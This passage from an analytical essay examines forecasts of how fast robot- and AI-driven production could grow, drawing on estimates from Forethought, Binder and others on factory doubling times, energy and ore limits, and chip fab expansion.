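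Lee draws a different lesson from robots that already work. Six years before the debate, he had written about Starship's wheeled delivery robots, which carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they are still uncommon, even though the company has grown a lot. He doesn't think they needed a major breakthrough, and suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins held them back. He also recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but that predicting how long it would take to reach 99.99% proved very hard.

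Remote control could help settle whether hardware or AI is the main obstacle. If a skilled person operating a humanoid remotely can repair a machine at a reasonable speed, the hardware is good enough for that job and better AI should be able to do it. If the person fails, the robot needs better hardware first. Running the same robot for a year would test Lee's other concern, that it would break down too often.

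Cotra and Lee are closer to agreeing on a weaker milestone, in which AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. They disagree about how many people AI would still need. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough if millions of robots did most of the work. Lee expects far more, because the few tasks that robots can't do are scattered across the world. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person 1% of the time, someone has to live near it.

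*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) gives a longer estimate. It lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive without people, including self-repair, spare parts and energy supply. It suggests that AI could take more than a century to become fully self-sustaining at current levels of technology, but that human help could shorten this considerably. Yamakawa asked chatbots to rate the difficulty of each technology from one to five, where five meant that it might take over a century. This method is weak because the result mostly reflects the text the chatbots were trained on.

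Evidence from 2026 partly supports both Cotra and Lee. The rapid growth in humanoid shipments fits Cotra's forecast, as do the results from Xiaomi and Generalist AI, which suggest that general-purpose robotics is not stagnating. The small role of humanoids in manufacturing and Tesla's trouble with Optimus's hands fit Lee's forecast. Cotra would like researchers to track how many people are still needed to produce chips, power and robots. She guesses it is tens of millions today.

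## How fast could automated factories double?

If AI and robots could do all the work of production, they might double the world's factories and machines about once a year with today's technology. The first doubling would probably take around four years, because the present economy makes too little machinery to double faster. These estimates cover only growth after full automation, not when or whether full automation will happen.

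### How soon would a robot pay for itself?

Forethought imagines humanoid robots that can do any manual job and build more robots without human help. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running day and night would work three times as many hours, and Forethought supposes that good direction by AI would make each hour twice as productive. The robot's work would then be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

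Binder estimates a payback time of six weeks. He puts almost the same value on the robot's work, $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours in a year, or about $263,000, but he assumes a lower price for the robot, $30,000. Most of the gap between six weeks and five months therefore comes from a guess about the price of a robot that doesn't exist yet.

A robot can earn back its price before it has earned enough to produce another robot. The $100,000 price includes a share of the factory's cost, which the owner normally spreads over many years of production. Suppose this share is $10,000 and the owner spreads the cost over ten years. For the number of robots to double in one year, the number of factories must double too, so one year's robots must cover the full cost of the new factories. The share then rises to $100,000, which raises the cost of a robot to $190,000 and the payback time to nine and a half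 months.

New factories also take one or two years to build, and Forethought expects that building them in weeks would cost much more. These corrections lengthen its estimated doubling time to between one and two years. Free AI labour for design and management might halve that to about a year or less. Forethought later puts the first doublings at "a few years", which isn't entirely consistent with this estimate. It adds that the world's stock of robots last took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled every two years or so.

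Binder expects investors in the early robot boom to bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive for a while. Calculations that use today's prices are therefore likely to be too optimistic about the first few years.

### How much do factories produce from their machinery?

Forethought puts more weight on a second method, which compares what factories produce with the buildings and equipment they use. It reports that US manufacturers added $2.6 billion of value in 2022 with $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures should almost certainly be in trillions, because $5.4 billion is far too small a share of the roughly $27 trillion that Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), estimates for all private equipment and structures in the country. If manufacturers made nothing but factories and machines,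 they would reproduce their capital in about 2.1 years (5.4/2.6), and the unit error doesn't change this ratio.

That figure assumes that the new machines sit idle until the whole stock has been copied. If each one started work as soon as it was finished, growth would compound, and the doubling time would be 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the payback time, or 17 months. If a tenth of the capital also wore out each year, the doubling time would rise to 22 months.

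Forethought shortens its two-year doubling time to one year or less, mainly because robots can work through the night and AI management might raise productivity two- to fourfold. That estimate of the gain from management looks generous. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces roughly 50% more than an average plant from the same inputs, and Binder assumes AI could close only about a third of the productivity spread between plants.

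A more basic problem is that manufacturers don't mine their own ore, generate most of their own power or construct their own buildings. The capital of the industries that do these things would have to double too.

### What if every industry has to grow together?

Input-output analysis keeps track of all these industries at once. The economist Wassily Leontief developed it in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from every other. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Von Neumann, who had a hand in this subject too, worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. The equation is

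(I − A)x = gBx

- x lists how much each industry produces in a year.
- A lists the goods that each industry uses up per unit of output, such as the steel in a car. I is the identity matrix, so (I − A)x is what remains after all industries have taken their inputs.
- B lists the capital that each industry needs per unit of yearly output, such as the presses in a car plant.
- g is the growth rate. An economy growing at g needs gBx of new capital each year.

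The equation therefore requires everything left over to go into new capital. An invented economy with two industries shows how to solve it.

| To make one unit a year | Machines used up | Materials used up | Machines installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In matrix form, with a semicolon between rows, A = [0.1, 0.1; 0.3, 0.2] and B = [0.8, 0.6; 0, 0]. The second row of B is zero because only machines serve as capital.

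1. Spare materials are useless here, so the economy should make exactly as much material as it uses. If it makes 800 machines a year, it needs 300 units of material: 240 for the machines and 60 for making the material itself.
2. The two industries use up 80 + 30 = 110 machines. That leaves 690.
3. The industries need 0.8 × 800 + 0.6 × 300 = 820 installed machines to produce this much.
4. The growth rate is 690/820, or about 0.84 a year.

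With continuous growth, the doubling time is 0.69/g, or about 10 months. If a tenth of the installed machines wore out each year, 82 of the 690 would go to replacing them, g would fall to 0.74, and doubling would take 11 months.

Binder did this with US government tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. The technical version uses the 398 for which the tables match each product to the industry that mainly makes it. He accounted for wear and added roads, water systems and public power stations to the private capital. He then replaced human labour with machines. In his calculation, a $30,000 robot body does the work of about four manual workers by running round the clock, and a $425,000 share of a data centre does the mental work of about 130 workers.

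The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row adds a complication to the rows above it.

| | Today's working hours | Round-the-clock shifts | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI cost nothing | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and AI at expected cost | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New capital takes time to start work | 18 | 14 | 9 |
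| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder thinks a real automated economy would fall between the last two columns, since robots could work all night but machines would still need to cool down and have their tools changed. His headline figure of about a year fits that range. He also says an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. That figure seems to leave out delays and costlier mining, since the table gives 26 months with both included and growth cut roughly in half by consumption.

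The cost of AI matters more than Binder's essay suggests. He writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in his technical results it lengthens the doubling time with round-the-clock shifts from 11 months to 18. The increase may also be more than tenfold, because the figure of 130 workers per server rests on an estimate that matching a human brain takes 10^15 FLOP per second, and the plausible range around that estimate spans four orders of magnitude. In reply to a reader, Binder accepted that AI needing 1,000 times as much computing could be a strong drag on growth, though he expected the cost to fall quickly.

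The result doesn't depend much on using American data. With free labour, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives doubling times from about 12 months in France and Finland to 22 months in Germany, leaving out Britain and Ireland, whose figures are unreliable. Leontief's steel forecast is weaker support than it may seem, because it covered five years of fairly ordinary growth, and nobody has tested the method on an economy that doubles every year.

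### Why do build times matter more as growth speeds up?

Factories take time to build, and in a fast-growing economy the materials tied up in a half-built plant could have been producing more machines. Suppose that capital produces r times its own value each year and that all output becomes new capital after a delay of L years. The capital that starts work today comes from what the economy produced L years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of e^(gL). The growth rate is therefore the solution of

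g = r × e^(−gL)

If r is 0.8 and there is no delay, the economy doubles in about 10 months. A half-year delay makes that 14 months. If better technology made capital ten times as productive, raising r to 8, the economy would double every month without a delay, but every three and a half months with the same half-year delay. Unless people or robots also learn to build faster, further improvements in the machines shorten the doubling time less and less.

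Half a year is a reasonable estimate of the average delay today between adding materials to a factory and finishing it. This assumes the factory takes a year to build, because builders add materials gradually and the average delay is about half the construction time. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish a factory in three to six months.

Companies could also choose production methods that suit robots. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, today's methods rely heavily on machinery because human labour is expensive, and they use equipment that lasts for decades. An economy with cheap robot labour would do better with simpler machines and more workers. If labour were free, American production methods from 1947 would give more than twice the growth rate of today's methods. Robots also don't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments.

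Binder estimates that changes like these would bring the doubling time to four to eight months without any new inventions. He is most confident about removing what only human workers need, which alone would bring the doubling time to about nine and a half months. The other savings depend on rough estimates, such as how flimsy a machine can be and still do its job.

### How long would the first doubling take?

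These figures all describe an economy that has already been rebuilt for growth. Machinery is about 1% of US output now but would be 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and construction would rise from 5% to nearly 20%. An economy that mostly makes consumer goods and services can't switch quickly, because it needs machine tools to make more machine tools.

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder modelled the change while keeping people's consumption at its present level. He measured progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, since every industry needs power and power stations require a lot of capital. At today's working hours, that output would take 4.3 years to double, 1.9 years to double again and 1.5 years to double a third time. With round-the-clock shifts, the first doubling would take 2.4 years, but a half-year construction delay and 50% reinvestment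 would raise that to 4.3 years. In a more pessimistic case, with 30% reinvestment and a one-year delay, the first doubling would take almost seven years.

Growth could also start with a small investment. Binder considered investors who build a separate, fully automated sector and reinvest everything it makes. If they put in 13% of the country's output every year, about what the United States now spends on buildings and equipment, total output would double in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it would take about twelve. Cutting the investment 130-fold adds only seven years because the automated sector soon supplies nearly all of its own growth. It would therefore be hard to tell from the sector's size whether an industrial explosion had started. A sector that was doubling every year could be under 1% of the economy seven years before it matched everything else.

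### Would growth keep accelerating?

Forethought divides the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, fully autonomous factories make more factories. The doubling times above are for this stage. In the third, nanotechnology, tiny machines build things at very small scales.

Forethought guesses that the first stage could produce a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. It attributes a factor of two to better-directed workers, three to better-run firms, and another two to former office workers moving into manual jobs. Multiplying these factors assumes everyone has enough equipment, but a steel mill with twice the staff and excellent advice still has the same furnaces. The factor of three for firms is also hard to reconcile with the plant data in Binder's series. Output would probably rise, but a tenfold gain seems implausible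 without many more machines.

In the second stage, growth could accelerate because products tend to get cheaper as their makers gain experience, a pattern called the learning curve. Forethought collects estimates of how many times production must double for the cost to halve.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |
| Computer and other hardware | 1–2.5 |
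| Whole economy | 3 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |

The robot figure comes from an investment firm, ARK Invest, that published no supporting data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead uses the curve for solar panels, whose price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling. Going from about 100,000 robots to a billion a year would take at least 13 doublings. The calculation allows nearly 17, which would cut the price of a $100,000 robot by 97.5%, to $2,500. Solar panels did get that much cheaper, but a robot has many more kinds of part, and the cost of its materials may set a higher minimum price.

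If machines become half as expensive to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so Forethought reasons that the growth rate doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the cost halves every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take one and a half, the next three take nine months, and so on. The total,

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years,

is finite, so output would become infinite after six years. That can't happen, which means that something must stop the acceleration before then. Forethought expects 1 to 5 doublings per halving, which would put this impossible date between 2 and 10 years away. The formula is useful for the first few doublings at most.

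Cheaper robots alone would not produce this acceleration. In Binder's model, making robots and AI free shortens the doubling time only from 15 months to 14 at today's working hours, because most of the economy's capital is in other things, such as buildings, machine tools and power stations. These would have to get cheaper at a similar pace. Forethought acknowledges that any kind of capital whose cost falls slowly as more of it is built could slow the growth of everything else.

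### How fast do living things double?

Forethought looks to biology for an upper limit on doubling speed. It sets bacteria aside because they may be too simple to build anything as complicated as a modern economy, and uses fruit flies and rats instead because they have brains. From their doubling times, it concludes that machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

But a fly eats food that other organisms made, so it resembles a robot that assembles copies of itself from delivered parts. Plants are a fairer comparison. A reader commenting on Forethought's note cited duckweed, a floating plant that can double in a day or two, as evidence that solar panels need not take a year to pay back the energy used to make them. The fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions. However, *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that algae can't generate electricity, hold a large solid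 shape or send energy over long distances. Biology shows that fast self-replication is physically possible, but not that a machine economy could match it.

These speeds are partly due to small size, because a small object has more surface for its weight and can take in materials faster. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a man who had proposed a self-reproducing machine shop argued that most industrial processes run N times faster when the machines are N times smaller. With machines a fifth of the usual size and a few other improvements, he estimated a doubling time of about five weeks. The small machines could later build full-sized ones. He found exceptions to the scaling rule, including ovens and electric motors, and it is hard to know how many more there are without a working shop.

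### Could energy grow fast enough?

A solar panel must produce as much energy as its manufacture took before it can contribute to growth. If this takes T years, a solar-powered economy can't grow faster than 1/T a year, even if nothing else limits it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that T is about 1.6 years for today's solar power, including the energy that suppliers use, so doubling would take at least 13 months. Fossil-fuelled power plants produce the energy used to build them in about a month, but an economy growing this fast would soon run into the limits of oil supply and the climate.

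Binder also sketched a solar system designed to spread as fast as possible. Its panels are thin plastic film with a layer of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light well. Robots unroll the film on the ground and staple it down. The panels last one year instead of 25, which is enough in an economy that doubles every few months, because a panel only has to last longer than it takes to replace itself. Iron batteries store power for the night. With a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system would take about 10 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Counting the factories that make it and the time to build them, its doubling time would be at least 16 days.

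This design exists only on paper and was worked out with the help of an AI model. One catalyst in the battery would have to last a year, but researchers have shown it working for only some hundreds of hours. After a few doublings of world power use, the panels would need more caesium than known reserves contain, unless engineers found a substitute. Even if the payback time were five times as long as estimated, it would still be much shorter than today's. The design mainly shows that energy doesn't rule out doubling times of weeks or a few months. Binder accepts that complex products such as robots and chips have longer supply chains and may hold growth back more.

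Forethought's researchers have since discussed the case for weekly doublings, which they associate with later technology. Binder thinks nanotechnology would not automatically double that fast, because tiny machines that store power overnight or send it across a country would still need batteries and wires. If they did everything locally, he can't rule out doublings every few days.

### Would the ores run out?

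Faster growth would use up the best deposits sooner. Miners now get copper from rock that is about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900. When the concentration halves, they have to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of copper, so they need roughly twice as much machinery. Binder estimates that the machinery needed per tonne would double if the economy grew fivefold and increase 3.3-fold if it grew tenfold.

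This would barely affect total growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed ten times as much capital, the growth rate in his model would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment if the equipment can be somewhat bulkier.

But the copper estimates extend only to a tenfold increase, which is just over three doublings and might take four years. Around that point, the copper content of ore would approach 0.1%. Below that level, most copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Forethought replies that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. They usually had decades to do so. An economy that doubled every year would have much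 less time, although it would have far more researchers if they were AI.

Oil is a harder limit. Building four times today's capital with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil. In Binder's model, switching entirely to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 17 or 18, not counting construction delays. His solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage, and he agreed with a reader who objected that this was far too little, so the switch would probably slow growth more than that.

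### What if people still have to do some of the work?

Many economists doubt that machines will be able to do everything, and the few tasks left to humans could limit total output. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". In their model every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite.

Suppose production consists of 20 equally important tasks, and total output is the harmonic mean of what the tasks produce. At the start, each task produces 1, so the total is 20/20 = 1. If machines then increase the output of 19 tasks without limit while people keep doing the last one as before, the total approaches a ceiling of 20/(0 + 0 + … + 1) = 20.

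Binder answers that the workers whom robots replaced in the other 19 tasks could move to the last one. Even if every product needed a fixed amount of each task, production could then grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of people, and he expects AI to have learned the last task by then. This is a good reply to the claim that a few hard-to-automate tasks would prevent an industrial explosion from starting, but it is weaker as a forecast of how long one would last. Displaced workers may not have the right skills or live near the mine where they are needed, as Lee pointed out in his debate with Cotra. If the last task still required people, growth would eventually slow to the pace at which they could do it.

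Jones and Tonetti find that slowly improving human labour constrains output even when rapidly improving machines do most tasks. They warn that their numbers are very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate the past pace of automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches the opposite result with a model in which production generates data that helps automate further tasks. In that model, the economy can become fully automated, with unlimited output, in a finite time. Both conclusions follow largely from what the economists assume about the last tasks left to humans, so neither shows whether machines will be able to do them.

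Binder acknowledges that his calculation can't settle the question either. He writes that predictions of slow growth are implicitly predictions that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. He discusses the series in the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026). Vasco Grilo, who reposted the episode, commented that the work shows that an industrial explosion is possible, but shows very little about how likely it is. Some sceptics still expect a large change. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts that AI will speed up growth, but by orders of magnitude less than the explosive forecasts.

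### Would people adopt it, allow it and want it?

New technologies usually take years to spread. Binder considers this delay minor compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread faster than cars or railways did, because employing them would be more like hiring skilled staff than installing a new system. A single delay like this would shift the growth curve later without making it less steep.

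Regulation could lower the growth rate if it delayed every new plant. In the simple model of build times, with r at 0.8, a year-long inspection of each finished factory before it opened would raise the average delay from 6 months to 18, and the doubling time from 14 months to about 20.

Binder argues that an outright ban would push production to the nearest place that allowed it, and that the profits would tempt every government. That is plausible for large countries. A small country would have trouble, because his calculation is for replicating a whole industrial economy, with hundreds of industries supplying one another. The country would have to import many of its machines and parts, and the countries that made them could refuse to sell.

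Demand might run out too. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that automated factories can keep building factories whether or not consumers want anything, and that an arms race has no natural limit. Ordinary demand would probably be enough for the first few doublings, since Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. After that, growth would continue only if the owners of the machines wanted enormous amounts of something, such as weapons or computing power.

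## Could robots expand the supply of AI chips?

Robots could increase the supply of AI chips by building more chip factories (fabs), but AI will probably get better at writing software and designing chips well before robots do that. Machines already do most of the routine work in a running fab, but people still construct the building, make the equipment and work out why chips fail. A new fab also takes years to reach full production.

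### From quartz to an AI chip

An AI chip begins as quartz and ends up in a data centre, mounted beside stacks of memory. It almost certainly passes through TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. A market analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) says every leading AI chip still runs through TSMC's factories.

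| Step | What machines do | What people still do | Who controls the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Purify silicon, grow it into a single crystal, slice and polish it | Mine quartz, tend furnaces, check quality | Two Japanese companies make about half |
| Lithography machines | Print circuit patterns on wafers with light | Build, install and repair the machines | ASML, in the Netherlands, for the most advanced type |
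| Chemicals and gases | Purify, mix and pipe them | Run the plants and test batches | A few specialist firms; a few countries for helium |
| Processing in the fab | Move wafers between tools and process them | Repair tools, trace faults, adjust settings | TSMC, for leading AI chips |
| Memory | Make memory chips and stack them | Much the same as in other fabs | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Packaging | Join processor and memory on one base | Set up equipment and investigate faults | Mainly TSMC |
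| Power | Generate and deliver electricity | Build and maintain plants and lines | Local utilities |

Lithography is the clearest case of dependence on one supplier. Lithography machines project a circuit pattern onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML's machines use. In 2021, according to The Brew's *The US wants to get better at manufacturing chips*, each of these machines had more than 100,000 parts, cost over $150 million and arrived about two years after it was ordered.

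Several other steps were short of capacity in 2026. Financial Express' *AI demand could outstrip chip supply for ‘years’, TSMC CEO warns* reports that SK Hynix expected waits for memory to stretch as far as 2028. It adds that disruption in the Strait of Hormuz had affected supplies of chemicals fabs need, and that TSMC had been watching its helium supply since March. Demand for TSMC's advanced packaging was growing by about 80% a year, according to t.media, and the company was trying to triple its capacity.

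Fabs also need a lot of electricity. The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, was worried about whether Taiwan's power supply could keep up with the company's expansion. Taiwan's economics ministry replied that there was no need to worry, but gave no supporting figures.

It is less clear whether fabs are short of equipment. In June 2026, Thubron's *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time"* listed equipment suppliers among the companies under strain. A month later, TSMC said in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* that it expected no bottlenecks in its expansion, because it plans with its tool suppliers well in advance. Both may be right, since suppliers could deliver everything TSMC had ordered and still be unable to equip as many fabs as its customers would like.

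Spending more money does not produce more chips quickly. TSMC spent about $41 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. In October, demand for AI chips still far exceeded what TSMC could supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026).

### Running a fab and building one

In a fab, vehicles on overhead tracks carry sealed boxes of wafers from tool to tool, and software decides where each box goes next. The work suits automation because the boxes are identical and the same movements repeat all day. In his debate with Cotra, Lee said he expected that fabs had already automated most of their routine tasks and needed people mainly when a machine goes wrong.

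He therefore asked whether replacing those people would make fabs run much faster. It probably wouldn't, since the tools already run day and night. Cotra replied that the main gain would come from having more fabs, because TSMC was not expanding fast enough for the demand she expected.

Building a fab involves much less repetition. Semiconductor Digest describes a large one with 40,000 square metres of cleanroom and 2,000 tools, each with an average of 50 connections to other equipment and to services. Robots would have to install tens of thousands of these connections, some of them for toxic gases, without contaminating the room.

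Robots would also have to make the chipmaking tools. ASML ships only a few dozen of its most advanced machines a year, so it has little reason to build the specialised production line that Drexler recommends. Such a line might be worthwhile if the world wanted thousands of these machines, but someone would have to design it, and ASML's suppliers would also need to expand. One of them, the German company Zeiss, is the only maker of the mirrors that focus the light.

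In April 2026 Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production, according to SemiWiki. He was responding to questions about TeraFab, Elon Musk's plan for fabs that would supply Tesla's cars, SpaceX's spacecraft and Optimus robots. Wei has an interest in discouraging a new competitor, but the construction company Exyte gives similar building times of about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. The company blames the difference on slow permits and on American builders not working around the clock.

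Robots could help with the second problem, since they could work at night. They would save less time in Taiwan, where builders already work faster, and they would not speed up permits anywhere.

The year or two after construction may be harder to shorten. An advanced chip goes through about 1,000 processing steps. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the chip, the share of working chips would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Reducing the chance to 0.01% would raise the share to about 90%. Engineers have to find which steps cause the failures, change the settings, and wait for more wafers to come through. More robots would not speed this up much unless the AI controlling them was good at finding the causes.

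A new generation of chip technology takes even longer. TSMC now plans on five to seven years to develop one, build the capacity and reach high-volume production. Robots that copied an existing fab could skip the development work, but their chips might be a generation behind by the time the new fab was running.

### How much of the knowledge is written down?

Much of what chip engineers know is tacit knowledge, skill and experience they have never written down. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop one particular machine from causing a fault.

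Cotra gave two answers. AI companies would have a strong financial incentive to train their systems on what those workers do, so AI might already have the knowledge by the time it was needed. Otherwise, a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee agreed that companies would try to automate these tasks.

TSMC's first fab in Arizona took nearly five years from groundbreaking to production, compared with about two for a fab in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. The five years probably include planning, since TSMC broke ground in 2021 and, according to Focus Taiwan, began commercial production at the end of 2024. Even three and a half years is slow for a company that had built many fabs and could consult all its own experts.

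The delay was partly due to a lack of local experience. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* notes that nobody had built a large fab in the United States for more than 20 years, so few American builders knew how. But Tom's Hardware also mentions labour problems and soaring costs, and permits probably added time too, so missing tacit knowledge explains only part of the delay.

TSMC's first Japanese fab went more smoothly. Construction in Kumamoto started in April 2022, and mass production began at the end of 2024. But the fab makes older, simpler chips, and Japan already had many experienced suppliers.

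The later Arizona fabs support Cotra's view better. Now that TSMC knows the contractors and the likely problems, it plans to build each one in about two years, and it has moved mass production at the second fab forward from 2028 to late 2027. This suggests that a company can learn much of what it was missing from one difficult project. But TSMC had experienced people on hand while it learned, and Lee's thought experiment removes those people.

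Fabs may be better places for AI to acquire this knowledge than most factories. Their tools record temperatures, pressures and many other measurements for every wafer, so the data show the effects of an engineer's adjustments even if nobody explains them. The tools record much less of what technicians know by feel, such as when a valve is about to stick. AI might therefore learn to adjust a fab's settings some time before robots can repair its equipment.

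### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares three ways AI could speed up its own progress. In the chip production feedback loop, robots build fabs and the extra chips improve AI. AI could also write better software for training and running models, or design better chips and better ways to manufacture them.

They measure all three by effective compute, which counts software improvements as additional computing power. If a new training method gets the same result with half the FLOP, effective compute has doubled.

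| Loop | Main delay today | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 |
| Chip technology | Many months to produce new chips in quantity | About 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | About 80% | About 5 on Earth, 9 more using all of the Sun's output |

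Advances in software and chip technology are likely to come before growth in chip production, because they don't depend on capable robots. Software advances should start first, because chip specialists pass on much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, outside the AI companies.

The delays in the table roughly describe current practice. The percentages are judgements about what would happen after full automation if regulation and conflict didn't interfere. They are not forecasts that full automation will happen.

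Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on how many times a loop's output doubles when its inputs double. If it doubles more than once, progress accelerates. For software, they cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Because progress would fade at the low end of that range, they put the chance of acceleration at only about half. For chip technology, past data suggests that doubling all research inputs led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. They expect a smaller gain if only the thinking work doubles, and an even smaller one as chips approach physical limits.

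The 80% for chip production comes from a simpler argument. Twice as many robots can build twice as many fabs and robots, which gives an answer of exactly one, and better robots push it higher. This is convincing if robots can reproduce everything they need. If they could build fabs but not ASML's machines, doubling the robots would not double the chips. The 80% therefore applies only if robots have already taken over the whole supply chain, which is the most doubtful part.

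The loop would attract plenty of investment. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and earns $20 or even $200 an hour doing the work of a human knowledge worker. Investors would then put trillions of dollars into making more chips. But in this example, as in Binder's account, advanced AI already exists.

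Chip production could matter more if software improvements ran out early. Davidson and colleagues describe scenarios in which AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and a large expansion of industry. AI might then do most human cognitive work before robots build any chip factories, but need chips from those factories to become much more capable.

### How much computing is physically possible?

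Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses energy to estimate how far chip production could grow. In early 2025, data centres used 1–1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10–20% of that, so AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world total.

1. AI's share could perhaps rise 100-fold, to 10–30%.
2. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy that people capture about 3,000-fold.
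3. Together these give 100 × 3,000 = 300,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude.
4. Capturing all of the Sun's output in space would add roughly another factor of a billion, or nine orders of magnitude.

AI's starting share is a fairly ordinary estimate, but its possible future share is a guess. The factor of 3,000 is extreme because it would raise the world's average rate of energy use from about 20 terawatts to 60,000 terawatts. That is more than half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, some of which people would presumably want to keep for crops and forests. Five orders of magnitude is better read as a physical ceiling than as a likely outcome, and this is even more true of the figure for the whole Sun.

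The first 100-fold increase, nearly seven doublings, only requires AI to use a larger share of the world's existing power supply. But power could run short much sooner in the places where companies want to build fabs and data centres, as Wei fears may happen in Taiwan.

For chip technology, Forethought starts from Landauer's limit, the least energy an ordinary computer must use to erase one bit of information. At this limit, one joule could erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. If each FLOP erases about 10 bits, the most efficient chip could perform 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Current chips perform about 10^13, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. Only about two of those orders of magnitude seem to be available with today's kind of chip. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go beyond the limit.

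The estimate for software is the least certain. It assumes that a future model, GPT-6, takes 10^29 FLOP to train, compared with 10^24 for a human brain's lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore reduce training compute by five orders of magnitude. Better data and better learning methods than the brain's might reduce it by another four to ten, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. Nobody knows whether one FLOP in a computer is as useful as one in a brain, and the additional four to ten orders of magnitude are largely a judgement about how much room for improvement evolution left.

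### What would six years of new fabs add?

Suppose fab capacity doubles every two years. After six years, fabs would make 2^3 = 8 times as many chips a year. If capacity had already been growing at that rate and few chips wore out, the total number in use would also be eight times as large.

Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* forecasts that TSMC's capacity for its newest chips will grow by 70% a year through 2028, doubling every 16 months. This is an optimistic pace for growth without robots, because any new generation grows quickly at first from a base of almost nothing. TSMC also converts some equipment from older generations to newer ones, which adds capacity for advanced chips without adding to total capacity.

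The gain from software can be estimated from recent trends. Davidson and colleagues cite a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts the growth in physical training compute at about fourfold a year, so software would account for the remaining factor of 2.5 a year, or about 240 (2.5^6) over six years. If physical compute grew fivefold a year instead, software would account for a factor of two a year, or 64 over six years.

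For chip design, suppose that each chip's computing power doubles every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law. The last column uses Davidson and colleagues' rule of thumb that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

| Source of growth | Assumed rate | Increase after six years | GPT-sized jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| More fabs | 2× every two years | 8× | 0.3 |
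| Better chips | 2× every two years | 8× | 0.3 |
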